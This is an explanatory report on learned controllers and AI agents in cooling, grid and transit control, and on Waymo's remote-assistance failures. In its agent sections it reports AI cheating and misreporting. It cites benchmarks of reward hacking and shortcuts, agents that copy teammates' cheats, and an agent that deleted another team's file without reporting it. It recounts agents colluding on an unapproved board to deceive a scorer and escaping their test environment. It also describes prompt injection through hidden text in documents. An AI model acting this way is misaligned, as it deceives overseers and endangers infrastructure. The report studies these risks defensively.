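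This is a common-cause failure because several safeguards rely on one sensor. Automatic data checks caught many sensor problems in Luo and colleagues' trials, but people found others only by watching the controller closely or after it had lost control of the plant. Slow drift is particularly hard to detect because the networks retrain every day and learn to treat the drifting values as normal. A separate thermometer that the controller doesn't use would be a better check than repeating the same limit.

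### A reward that leaves something out

Suppose every sensor is accurate but the controller's reward depends only on energy use. Stopping a chiller for half an hour saves 50 kilowatt-hours, worth $5, but restarting it causes $20 of wear. The controller is rewarded for each stop, even though the owner loses a net $15.

The uncertainty estimate doesn't help, since the networks may predict the 50 kilowatt-hours almost perfectly but can't measure whether energy was the right thing to minimise. The temperature limits don't help either, because the water stays cold enough. Luo and colleagues prevented this problem by limiting how often chillers could switch on and off, but somebody had to recognise the need for that limit.

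The cooling controller needed 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. Building managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations but found it very difficult to list them all in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other, which left the controller with no permitted action.

A badly chosen reward could lead a learned train dispatcher to make worse decisions. If every arrival earns one point, holding a train with 600 passengers so that two empty trains can arrive scores one point more than holding the empty trains. The interlocking would not prevent this. Similarly, language-model agents may cut corners to complete a task.

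Correcting a controller's unsafe actions before they take effect may work better than adding a penalty for every bad outcome to its reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes work that first trained a controller by imitation and then corrected its actions in this way, which led to far fewer temperature violations than adjusting the reward. The correction works only for dangers that somebody has specified.

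### Conditions absent from training

Uncertainty estimates are meant mainly for unfamiliar conditions. Ten networks initialised with different random values should disagree where they have little data, and the controller should then avoid the action. But the networks may sometimes agree and all be wrong.

Luo and colleagues found a likely source of such agreement. The conventional controller had nearly always made the same choices, so the training data contained little evidence of what other choices would do. The networks learned to predict energy use from the other measurements, and often their predictions did not depend on the proposed action. These predictions looked good on past data but gave the controller little basis for choosing between actions.

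The fix was to test the networks on relationships that engineers already understood. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at low demand but less at high demand. A network that predicted no difference failed the test. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes a stricter approach that builds such relationships into the model, so that a greater heat load can never reduce the predicted cooling power. These rules hold on days unlike any in the training data, provided the engineers have the physics right.

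Data centres have also changed. Luo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that demand for cooling in Google's data centres was fairly stable. Suppose a controller trained on such demand takes over cooling for a hall of AI processors. At 10:00 the temperatures are normal, and it chooses an energy-saving setting that passes every check. At 10:01 a large training job starts. The controller's next scheduled decision is at 10:05, and by then the processors may have slowed down automatically to avoid overheating. As with trains in a deadlock, the hardware is undamaged, but the customer loses computing time.

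Yokogawa says its learned controllers can cope, to a certain extent, with situations they have not encountered before. But Wangda Zuo, a Penn State engineer, told Tomorrow's World Today (*New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%*) that existing data-trained options "cannot effectively react to unfamiliar situations". Neither source is neutral, since Yokogawa is describing its own controllers and Zuo is developing a rival method based on physics.

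### What the fallback can still do

Data-centre cooling is a relatively safe place to try autonomous control because overcooling is usually harmless. If the learned controller behaves oddly, conventional rules can take over and cool the building more than necessary, which mostly just wastes electricity.

Whether the conventional controller is an adequate fallback depends on keeping a temperature margin. Phaidra says that steadier temperatures allow operators to supply warmer water and reduce the work of the chillers. But data centres had been overcooling partly because conventional controllers react slowly. If an operator gives up the margin and the learned controller then stops during a sudden rise in load, the conventional controller will still take several minutes to react, but will start with warmer water, and may no longer be adequate. Operators could test this by deliberately switching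 to it at the new temperature, preferably while the processors are busy.

Trains have no comparable neutral state, since stopping them all is itself a service failure. A railway could fall back on first come, first served, which in Naldini and colleagues' scenarios would mean roughly 40% more delay than self-organisation. The extra delay might be tolerable for an afternoon, but the fallback would not undo a deadlock. If the learned dispatcher has already filled all four tracks at A and B, changing the dispatching method will not free the trains, and somebody still has to back one out.

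## AI agents in grid and transit control rooms

The cooling controller that DeepMind, Google and Trane tested could set 12 values, and engineers could limit each one. An agent built on a large language model can take a much more open set of actions. The model reads a request and writes either an answer or a call to a tool, such as a database query or a power flow calculation. Ordinary software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text. The model then reads everything again and writes the next step, repeating this until it writes a final answer.

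In principle, an AI agent in a grid control room could read an email about maintenance, check the weather, work out which power line will overload, and order a power station to reduce its output. Most of the projects below stop before that last step.

### What the agents do so far

SUNTInsight answers questions about buses in Salvador, Brazil. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Turns Transit Data Into More Targeted Decisions* (2026), it lets transit managers explore passenger data in ordinary language and leaves the decisions to them. The researchers who built it tested it on records of past journeys, not in live dispatching.

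Argonne National Laboratory in the United States has built GridMind, an agentic system that interprets grid calculations for operators and that the laboratory describes as a "co-pilot". Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also in the United States, is working with Amazon's cloud division on tools for dealing with storms, wildfires and attacks on the grid. These tools combine a language model's pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of physics, partly to reduce made-up answers. The laboratory plans to test them in its own operations centre, according to the science news site AZoM.

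One of the laboratory's engineers argues that operators need such help because people cannot keep up with data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. But a language-model agent usually takes seconds over each step, so it can't respond in time either. It could help operators prepare for a sudden change, but faster automatic equipment would still have to respond to it.

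On 22 July 2026, the US Department of Energy announced 278 projects under its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. Nearly all the awards are for Phase I, which tests whether an idea works, according to the trade magazine POWER. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) won an award for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for distribution systems, the local networks that deliver power to customers.

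Siemens Energy leads a project called "Autonomous Topology Control at Scale" with a Florida utility, a national laboratory and a university. Its AI will look for ways to relieve overloaded lines by switching grid equipment on or off, and rank the options by risk. Despite the project's name, operators will review every recommendation before anyone acts on it. KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026) reports that an Arizona State University team also plans to offer solutions to grid operators.

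The University of Utah's award comes closer to autonomous dispatching, though of computing jobs rather than power stations. The university's SCI Institute describes one agent that estimates the cost of each data-centre job, a second that models possible grid conditions, and a third that selects actions within set constraints. The aim is to move flexible jobs to times when the grid can power them more easily.

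| System | Stage | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| SUNTInsight | Tested on real transit data | Transit managers |
| GridMind | Built by a laboratory | Grid operators |
| Pacific Northwest and Amazon | In development, with laboratory tests planned | Grid operators |
| Siemens Energy | Announced, Phase I | Grid operators, after reviewing each option |
| University of Utah | Announced | Agents, within constraints |
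| EPRI | Announced | Unclear |

None of these projects shows a language-model agent issuing live dispatch instructions to trains, buses or generators. That is weak evidence about what utilities do privately, or about practice in China, since all but one of the projects are American. In September, New York's regulators ordered utilities to list every use of AI because the extent of its use "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive (2026). That month, the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper said it would use agentic AI to carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to say which ones.

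Emerald AI's software already converts utilities' requests to data centres into targets for reducing power use. It may not need a language model, but it has the kind of operating limits that an agent would need. The utility and the data centre agree in advance on the largest reduction, the minimum notice, how often events can occur, and how long they can last. The data centre also sets a floor that protects its critical work. Emerald AI says utilities keep full authority over dispatch.

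### Answers without a query

When a manager asks SUNTInsight for data, the model writes a database query, and the software runs it and displays it beside the results. In one test, the researchers asked about a single bus line between 7 and 8 a.m. on 5 March 2026. The query returned 428 records from 103 stops, which showed crowding mostly in certain neighbourhoods. Turning some buses back early to serve those neighbourhoods would therefore make more sense than adding buses along the whole line.

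During development, however, several smaller language models sometimes answered as though they had queried the database when they had not. These invented answers could still include plausible neighbourhoods and passenger numbers. A manager who acted on one would be moving buses away from passengers who needed them. In London in 1992, the dispatch software at least started from a real radio report or button press, which somebody could check with the crew.

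Larger models designed for reasoning performed more consistently, so the problem may be small with the best current models. But a utility that wants to keep sensitive grid data on its own computers may choose a smaller model. Because the surrounding software runs the queries, not the model, the utility can set that software to block any answer that cites data when no query ran. This check would not catch a real query about the wrong day, so it helps to display the query as well.

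### Mistakes that carry forward

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, its chance of completing $n$ steps without an error is

$$P(\text{no error}) = p^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps correctly. If it catches and corrects four out of five of its errors before the next step, the chance rises to 96%. Checking can therefore make a long task much safer, provided the agent does it.

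Agents sometimes skip verification steps. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that required several tool calls in sequence and offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping verification. The models exploited shortcuts at rates from 0% to 13.9%. Thaman also linked tasks into chains as a stand-in for longer work. The benchmark measures shortcuts rather than honest mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence about how errors accumulate, but skipping a check can leave an honest mistake undetected.

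Repeated optimisation provides some protection against this. Australia's dispatch engine takes in new measurements every five minutes, so once a faulty reading returns to normal, the next run can use the right value. An agent may instead rely on its own earlier notes. If it notes at step 2 that a line is out of service, although the line returned an hour ago, every later calculation can be free of arithmetic errors but still assume the wrong grid state. Asking the agent to review its reasoning may not help, because the reasoning follows from the note. To find the error, it would have to read the line's status again from the control system before acting.

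### Instructions hidden in the data

A language model receives both its operator's request and any documents it retrieves as text, and it can mistake part of a document for an instruction. A *prompt injection* attack exploits this by hiding instructions in the documents. For example, a contractor's maintenance notice might include an instruction to treat a working line as unavailable, written in white text that the operator can't see on the page. The agent would then plan around that line.

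In a competition that the security startup Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models. Instructions hidden in sources such as emails and websites succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks (The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*). Among current models, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers given 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%.

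Even a 2.3% chance of success is worrying if the attacker can keep trying. If every further set of 15 attempts had the same independent chance, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. That many attempts is probably too pessimistic an assumption for a control room, where few outsiders can put text in front of the agent so often. But attacks in the 2025 competition often worked on several models, so one malicious notice sent to ten utilities could cause a common-cause failure by misleading agents from different suppliers at the same time.

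SUNTInsight limits the damage an attack can do by restricting the model's database permissions and isolating the code it writes. These restrictions still apply when an attack manipulates the model. An agent that can only read the database cannot delete a vehicle's record, but it can still recommend sending the vehicle to the wrong place.

### Meeting the target by breaking the rules

An agent may also find a shortcut that satisfies its developers' check without doing the job properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, an agent told to clear an overload alarm on a power line might raise the line's limit in the monitoring software. The alarm would stop, but the line would stay overloaded. If a protective relay then disconnected the line, its power would shift to the neighbouring lines and might overload them too.

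Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary computer tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

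| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between neighbouring entries in the table are less certain than they look. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom entries, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

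Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for almost 0%, because agents meet chances to cheat many times a day (TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). How often a dispatching agent would meet one is unknown. If it handles $N$ tasks a day, a fraction $q$ of them offer a shortcut, and it takes the shortcut at rate $r$, it cheats about

$$N \times q \times r$$

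times a day. With 1,000 tasks and a rate of 0.8%, that is once every 12 or 13 days if 1% of the tasks offer a shortcut, and four times a day if half of them do.

The rate also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, compared with Gray Swan's 4.1% (IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*). One of the benchmark's developers says that explicit instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. A control room would have its own instructions, tools and permissions, so its rate could be higher or lower than either figure. The ranking may carry over better than the percentages, though this is also a guess.

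A utility could get more relevant numbers by testing the agent in a grid simulator with the tools it would have in operation, and including tasks where the quickest way to meet the target breaks a rule. Siemens Energy plans to test its prototype against traditional power-flow methods, which should show whether the suggested switching is physically sound. The project also aims to show that operators will accept the recommendations. As with the Frankfurt trains, a high acceptance rate would mean little unless operators also rejected bad recommendations.

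### How cheating spreads between agents

When several agents work in a control room, one agent's shortcut can spread to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with automated checks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

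Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Cheating also carried over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

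Vaid's tasks did not involve dispatching, and the instruction about visible tests probably encouraged cheating. But control rooms keep shared logs so the next shift knows what the last one did. If an agent raises a line's limit to silence an alarm, and a supervisor reverses the change and leaves a note, the log contains a description of the trick. Vaid's results suggest removing that description from the records other agents read, while keeping a copy for investigators.

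In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, according to Faisal. Agents also escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Operators should check whether their agents can exchange messages before assuming that the agents will make independent errors.

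### When more grid operators have AI

Agents can also interfere with each other without copying anything. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025), from the research organisation RAND, simulates a grid with two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much to take on behalf of consumers. Each operator tries to maximise its own payoff, but all incur a penalty when supply and demand differ.

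At each step, the simulation cuts some operators off from communication at random and picks one operator to reconsider its choice. That operator selects action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{b \in S} e^{T u(b)}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the payoff and $S$ is the set of actions it can consider. A high $T$ makes the best action very likely, but worse ones remain possible. "AI" in this model has nothing to do with language. It means that an operator can consider every possible action, while operators without AI can consider only actions close to their current one.

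Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption, from one to twelve AI-equipped operators of each kind. With few adopters, the grid's overall score rose steadily towards its maximum. With more adopters, the score rose faster, but in a growing number of simulations the grid later fell into a much worse state and tended to stay there.

The cause was the size of the mistakes. Suppose a generator should stay at 100 MW. If its operator can change the output by only 5 MW at a time, a bad choice loses the system 5 MW, which the next operator can replace. If the operator can choose any output from 0 to 200 MW, a bad choice may cut it to zero, and a neighbour that can add only 5 MW per turn would need 20 turns to replace the loss. During that time, other AI-equipped operators may also make large mistakes. The operators without AI acted as a buffer because their mistakes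 were small.

RAND's public summary instead attributes the failure to confusion among operators without AI, who struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the model does not represent such confusion. This matters for policy because, in the simulation, limiting the size of each move would prevent the failure, while better training for the remaining human operators would not.

When Tapia and colleagues applied such a limit to everyone, the simulations settled at a stable score of about −970,000. This was far better than the bad state's score of about −4.5 million, but much worse than the roughly −15,000 that the grid averaged with very few AI adopters. They did not test a looser limit, which might do better.

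The study also varied three other advantages of AI separately: faster decisions, more reliable communication and a stronger tendency to pick the best action. None of them caused the decline. But a real AI system would probably have several of these advantages together, and one that considered more options while making fewer bad choices might avoid the problem. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on, and their grid has no lines that can overload and start a cascade. The simulations are a good reason to limit how far an agent can change a plant's output in one step, but they don't show how many AI-equipped operators are too many.

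### Reconstructing what an agent did

A utility investigating an agent's mistake would need to know what the agent read, what it did and why. Software outside the model can record the first two. The record has to include the full text of every document as it stood when the agent read it, because a web page or a maintenance notice may change later. It must also include each tool call and its result, the model version, the agent's permissions, and any approval by a person.

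SUNTInsight already logs prompts, queries, outputs and errors. Some evidence suggests that such logs would stay intact even if an agent misbehaved. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organisation METR, contains no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. In five of them, though, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review, so somebody has to check the log itself, not just the agent's report.

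The agent's own explanation is poor evidence of why it acted. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time (The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute used another language model to read each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions, but warns that this monitor may still have missed some cheating.

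Replaying the case is harder than it was for AEMO after its 2022 software fault, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Knuckey, writing in the trade publication RTO Insider, warns of "importing stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism". A single replay might therefore prove nothing, but many replays can show the likely cause. If an agent wrongly recommended disconnecting a line after reading a contractor's email, investigators could run the case 100 times with the email and 100 times without it. If the agent recommends the disconnection 92 times with the email and 3 times without it, the email very probably caused the recommendation, regardless of the explanation the agent generates.

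Investigators need to run the same model to test which part of the text affected the agent's decision. If the utility rents its model from a supplier, the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time the investigation starts. The utility's logs would still show what the agent read and did, but investigators could no longer run the test.

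## Waymo's remote assistance: a backlog in a blackout and a wrong answer

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars use machine-learning software to steer, brake and choose a path without anyone's approval. In uncertain situations, the software can request advice from a remote worker, so the service depends on remote workers being able to handle requests from the whole fleet at once. Many answers came too late in San Francisco in December 2025, and about three weeks later a remote worker gave a wrong answer in Austin, Texas.

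### How a car asks for advice

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents do not watch the cars drive. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, and a free agent with the right training answers it and then returns to a common pool. Some questions are as simple as whether anyone is in the car. For harder ones, the agent may suggest a path around an obstacle.

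In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the agents who support Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers advising human drivers. Waymo's letter rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who, it says, follow a flight from beginning to end. This difference matters for safety because an aircraft dispatcher may notice trouble that the pilots have missed, but a Waymo agent has no reason to look at a car whose software has high confidence in a wrong decision.

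The software keeps control of the car while it waits for a remote agent to answer, and it can reject the agent's advice. Waymo says that answers take seconds on average and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February, it had used the tool only in training. Tesla gives its remote operators more power, allowing them to drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

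A Waymo agent can therefore do little to override a car. The company's main override is to suspend the service and direct many cars at once to park.

### The afternoon of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) gave its account of the outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises paid rides in driverless cars. The first traffic signals went dark around noon. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then take turns. But in some cases the car sends a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

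For about five hours this caused no notable trouble. Waymo began returning some cars to their depot at about 3 p.m., but only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

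Waymo has not explained why the surge came so long after the first signals failed. Possible reasons include darkness, since the sun set shortly before 5 p.m., and heavier evening traffic.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, somebody had to retrieve it.

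Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all of the stops. Congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or an ordinary difficult merge may have caused some of them. The company also says that, without reviewing each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received.

Even so, the 96% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it describes how the stops ended and counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all the long stops had been at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. Most crossings evidently went well, though a single car in the wrong place can do a lot of damage.

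### Blocked ambulances and busy phone lines

SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, summarised the city's evidence from a public hearing on 2 March 2026. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which fits Waymo's figure of just under 4% of the stops. SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops rather than cars.

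Three cars are less than 0.4% of the 829 in the area, so they would barely change a fleet-wide average, even though they account for the most serious known effects of the day.

The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. The surge in requests that delayed answers to the cars also delayed answers on the hotline for police and firefighters, where the city reported one wait of almost an hour. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on these calls. Emergency calls to the city had meanwhile risen by 40%. If these second-hand figures are right, the stalled cars took up dispatchers' time when they were needed for the blackout, much as repeat calls did in London in 1992.

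Mayor Daniel Lurie texted reports to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 5:46 p.m. he told her that a car was blocking a fire truck on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended the service nine minutes later, but the texts suggest that Lurie did not learn of this immediately. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that the reported locations were clear and that the cars had gone before 7 p.m. The suspension stopped new rides but did not remove cars that were already stuck, and if Mawakana's account is right, clearing them took up to about an hour more.

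### How 70 agents can be plenty and then far too few

A simple queue with invented rates shows how the backlog could arise. If 800 cars share 70 agents and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, the agents can answer 140 requests a minute.

If each car sends one request per hour of driving, the agents receive about 13 a minute, or 9% of their capacity. Usually six or seven of them are busy, and a car practically never waits. If each car sends one every ten minutes, the agents use 54% of their capacity and can still answer almost at once.

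Now suppose a blackout makes every car ask after two minutes of driving. At first, 400 requests a minute arrive, far more than the agents can handle. The queue doesn't grow for ever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Once all the agents are busy, $N$ cars share $c$ agents who need $s$ minutes per request, so each car gets an answer every $Ns/c$ minutes. The car spends $d$ minutes of that time driving, $s$ minutes with an agent and the remainder, $w$, waiting:

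$$w = \frac{Ns}{c} - d - s = \frac{800 \times 0.5}{70} - 2 - 0.5 \approx 3.2 \text{ minutes}$$

| Driving time between requests | Agents' capacity in use | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | Almost none | 7 |
| 10 minutes | 54% | Almost none | 38 |
| 2 minutes | 100% | 3.2 minutes | 520 |

The last column assumes that a car stands still from when it sends a request until it receives a response. The results change sharply when each car sends requests more often than about every 5.2 minutes. If all the cars switch at once to sending a request every two minutes, the queue reaches 90% of its full length within five minutes.

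The staffing in this example is adequate as long as the cars have unrelated problems, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. If each car sent a request every two minutes, Waymo would need at least 160 agents to answer them all promptly, and about seven of those agents would be busy on a normal day.

Assuming 70 agents for 800 cars is also generous, because Waymo's 70 agents served its entire fleet. A proportional share for 800 cars would be about 19 agents. With 19 agents, if each car made a request every ten minutes, cars would already wait an average of about ten and a half minutes.

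On the other hand, agents have less to do if cars resolve most of their questions without an answer. A car that asks every two minutes but needs the answer only one time in five needs an agent every ten minutes, and 70 agents can cope with that. But this relief could disappear when the agents most need it. If the cars can no longer resolve any questions themselves, the agents' workload rises fivefold, even if the cars ask no more often than before. Something like this may have happened in San Francisco, since Waymo says that cars asking about dark signals wait for an agent to respond.

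### When more caution makes a fleet less safe

Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car at one junction. An agent would answer within seconds, so an engineer testing a single car would see only the benefit.

With 800 cars, however, the number of checks doesn't rise in proportion to each car's caution. In the example, each car becomes five times as cautious, requesting help every two minutes instead of every ten. The agents can raise their output only from 76 to 140 answers a minute, so the fleet gets fewer than twice as many checks, and the number of stationary cars rises from 38 to 520.

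If an unchecked crossing leads to a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 times and a check always prevents it, the 64 additional checks a minute prevent one dangerous mistake about every 26 hours. They also leave about 480 more cars standing still at any moment, some of them in front of ambulances. The checks could still be worthwhile if mistakes were much more common, so the right amount of caution depends on how busy the agents are as well as on how hard the junction is.

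Waymo's explanation fits this. It introduced the confirmation requests early on, when it had far fewer cars, and says they worked during smaller outages.

The harm also depends on where a car waits, since a car parked at the kerb can wait ten minutes without bothering anyone. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that the engineering definition of a safe stopped state needs a minimum standard. Under the usual classification, a "level 4" car must be able to reach such a state without human help. Smith thinks a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, the category for cars that still need a person ready to take over.

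Stopping as a fallback protects the car's passengers from a bad manoeuvre, but it creates a hazard when hundreds of cars stop in junctions. Other fallbacks that rely on people can also run out of capacity, as UK air traffic staff found in 2023 when they had to process flight plans by hand.

### What the two fixes would change

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had introduced an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. On 20 December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension, so an earlier warning could have saved much of that time. However, the alert doesn't add agents, and in the example the queue has almost fully formed after five minutes, which leaves a manager little time to read the alert, discuss it and decide. The alert would help most if it automatically stopped new rides in the area or sent cars to park before they reached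 a dark junction.

The second fix is more promising. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so the software can more often treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without requesting help. In the example, if each car sent a request every six minutes of driving instead of every two, the wait would nearly disappear.

Fewer questions also mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake, and one wrong mark could affect every car in the region. Police officers also direct traffic at junctions during blackouts, as they did in San Francisco. A car that has good reason to expect a four-way stop must still notice an officer waving it back. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because of how they handled manually controlled intersections. Waymo should therefore test the two situations together, although the recall doesn't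 show that the blackout fix caused the problem.

Neither fix determines which car an agent should help first. Smith suspects that companies lack good methods for sorting requests when there are too many, and he points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. In the example, an agent becomes free roughly every half second. If the car in front of an ambulance went to the head of the queue, it could get an answer in about 30 seconds instead of nearly four minutes. But someone would first have to identify that car, and the hotline that could have carried this information was also overloaded on 20 December. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a system for prioritising operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

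Both fixes also apply only to dark traffic signals. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo cars blocked traffic in at least two places before the company suspended the service, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. An alert based on the total queue length would cover floods as well as blackouts, provided the stranded cars sent help requests.

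The following week, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, after several days of talks with the city. Pausing service avoids the backlog completely, but it also means no rides. It works only when the disruption can be forecast, which a substation fire can't be.

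### Koopman's earthquake test

Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after Waymo's response to the blackout, regulators would be "derelict" not to demand some proof that the cars will handle an earthquake properly (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

Waymo responded to the criticism by pointing to the 7,000 successful crossings. It described the problem as a concentrated spike in requests and said it was addressing this by adapting its old confirmation rules to a larger fleet. In its later filing, it told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the Commission's new rules to address. It also described a team of incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call.

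Koopman has the better argument about what regulators should require. Waymo's explanation is plausible, but it concerns a blackout in which its cars and agents could still communicate. An earthquake might knock out the traffic signals, block roads and cut the mobile network all at once. Waymo says that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. That may work for one car with a faulty connection, but it is much less certain to work for 800 cars looking for space on damaged streets. Waymo could test this in simulation by turning off the signals, closing roads at random and disconnecting all the agents, then counting how many cars end up in the path of emergency vehicles.

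Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra agents would help with a surge like the one in San Francisco if they could start work within minutes. They could not help without a network, so cars would still need to be able to get out of the way by themselves.

### A correct stop and a wrong answer

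On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident.

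Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a driver behind did the same. A total of six vehicles, five of them with human drivers, passed the bus without a crash.

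The car had already stopped correctly before it requested help. If the agent had never replied, the car might have stayed there until the bus moved off. Waiting would have been safe here, but it was the problem at the dark junction in San Francisco. A designer therefore can't set one rule for all unanswered requests, and the car's software has to account for the harm that waiting could cause in each situation.

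It also needs to know how much to trust an answer. Imagine that the car's sensors put the chance of active signals at 95%, and that agents answer this kind of question wrongly one time in 50. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 28\%$$

The car should stay put even though the agent is right 98% of the time, because a 28% chance of passing children at an active bus stop is far too high. If a second agent also answers "No" without knowing the first answer, and the two make independent errors, the chance falls to about 0.8%. If the chance based on the sensors alone had been 50%, a single "No" would have lowered it to 2%.

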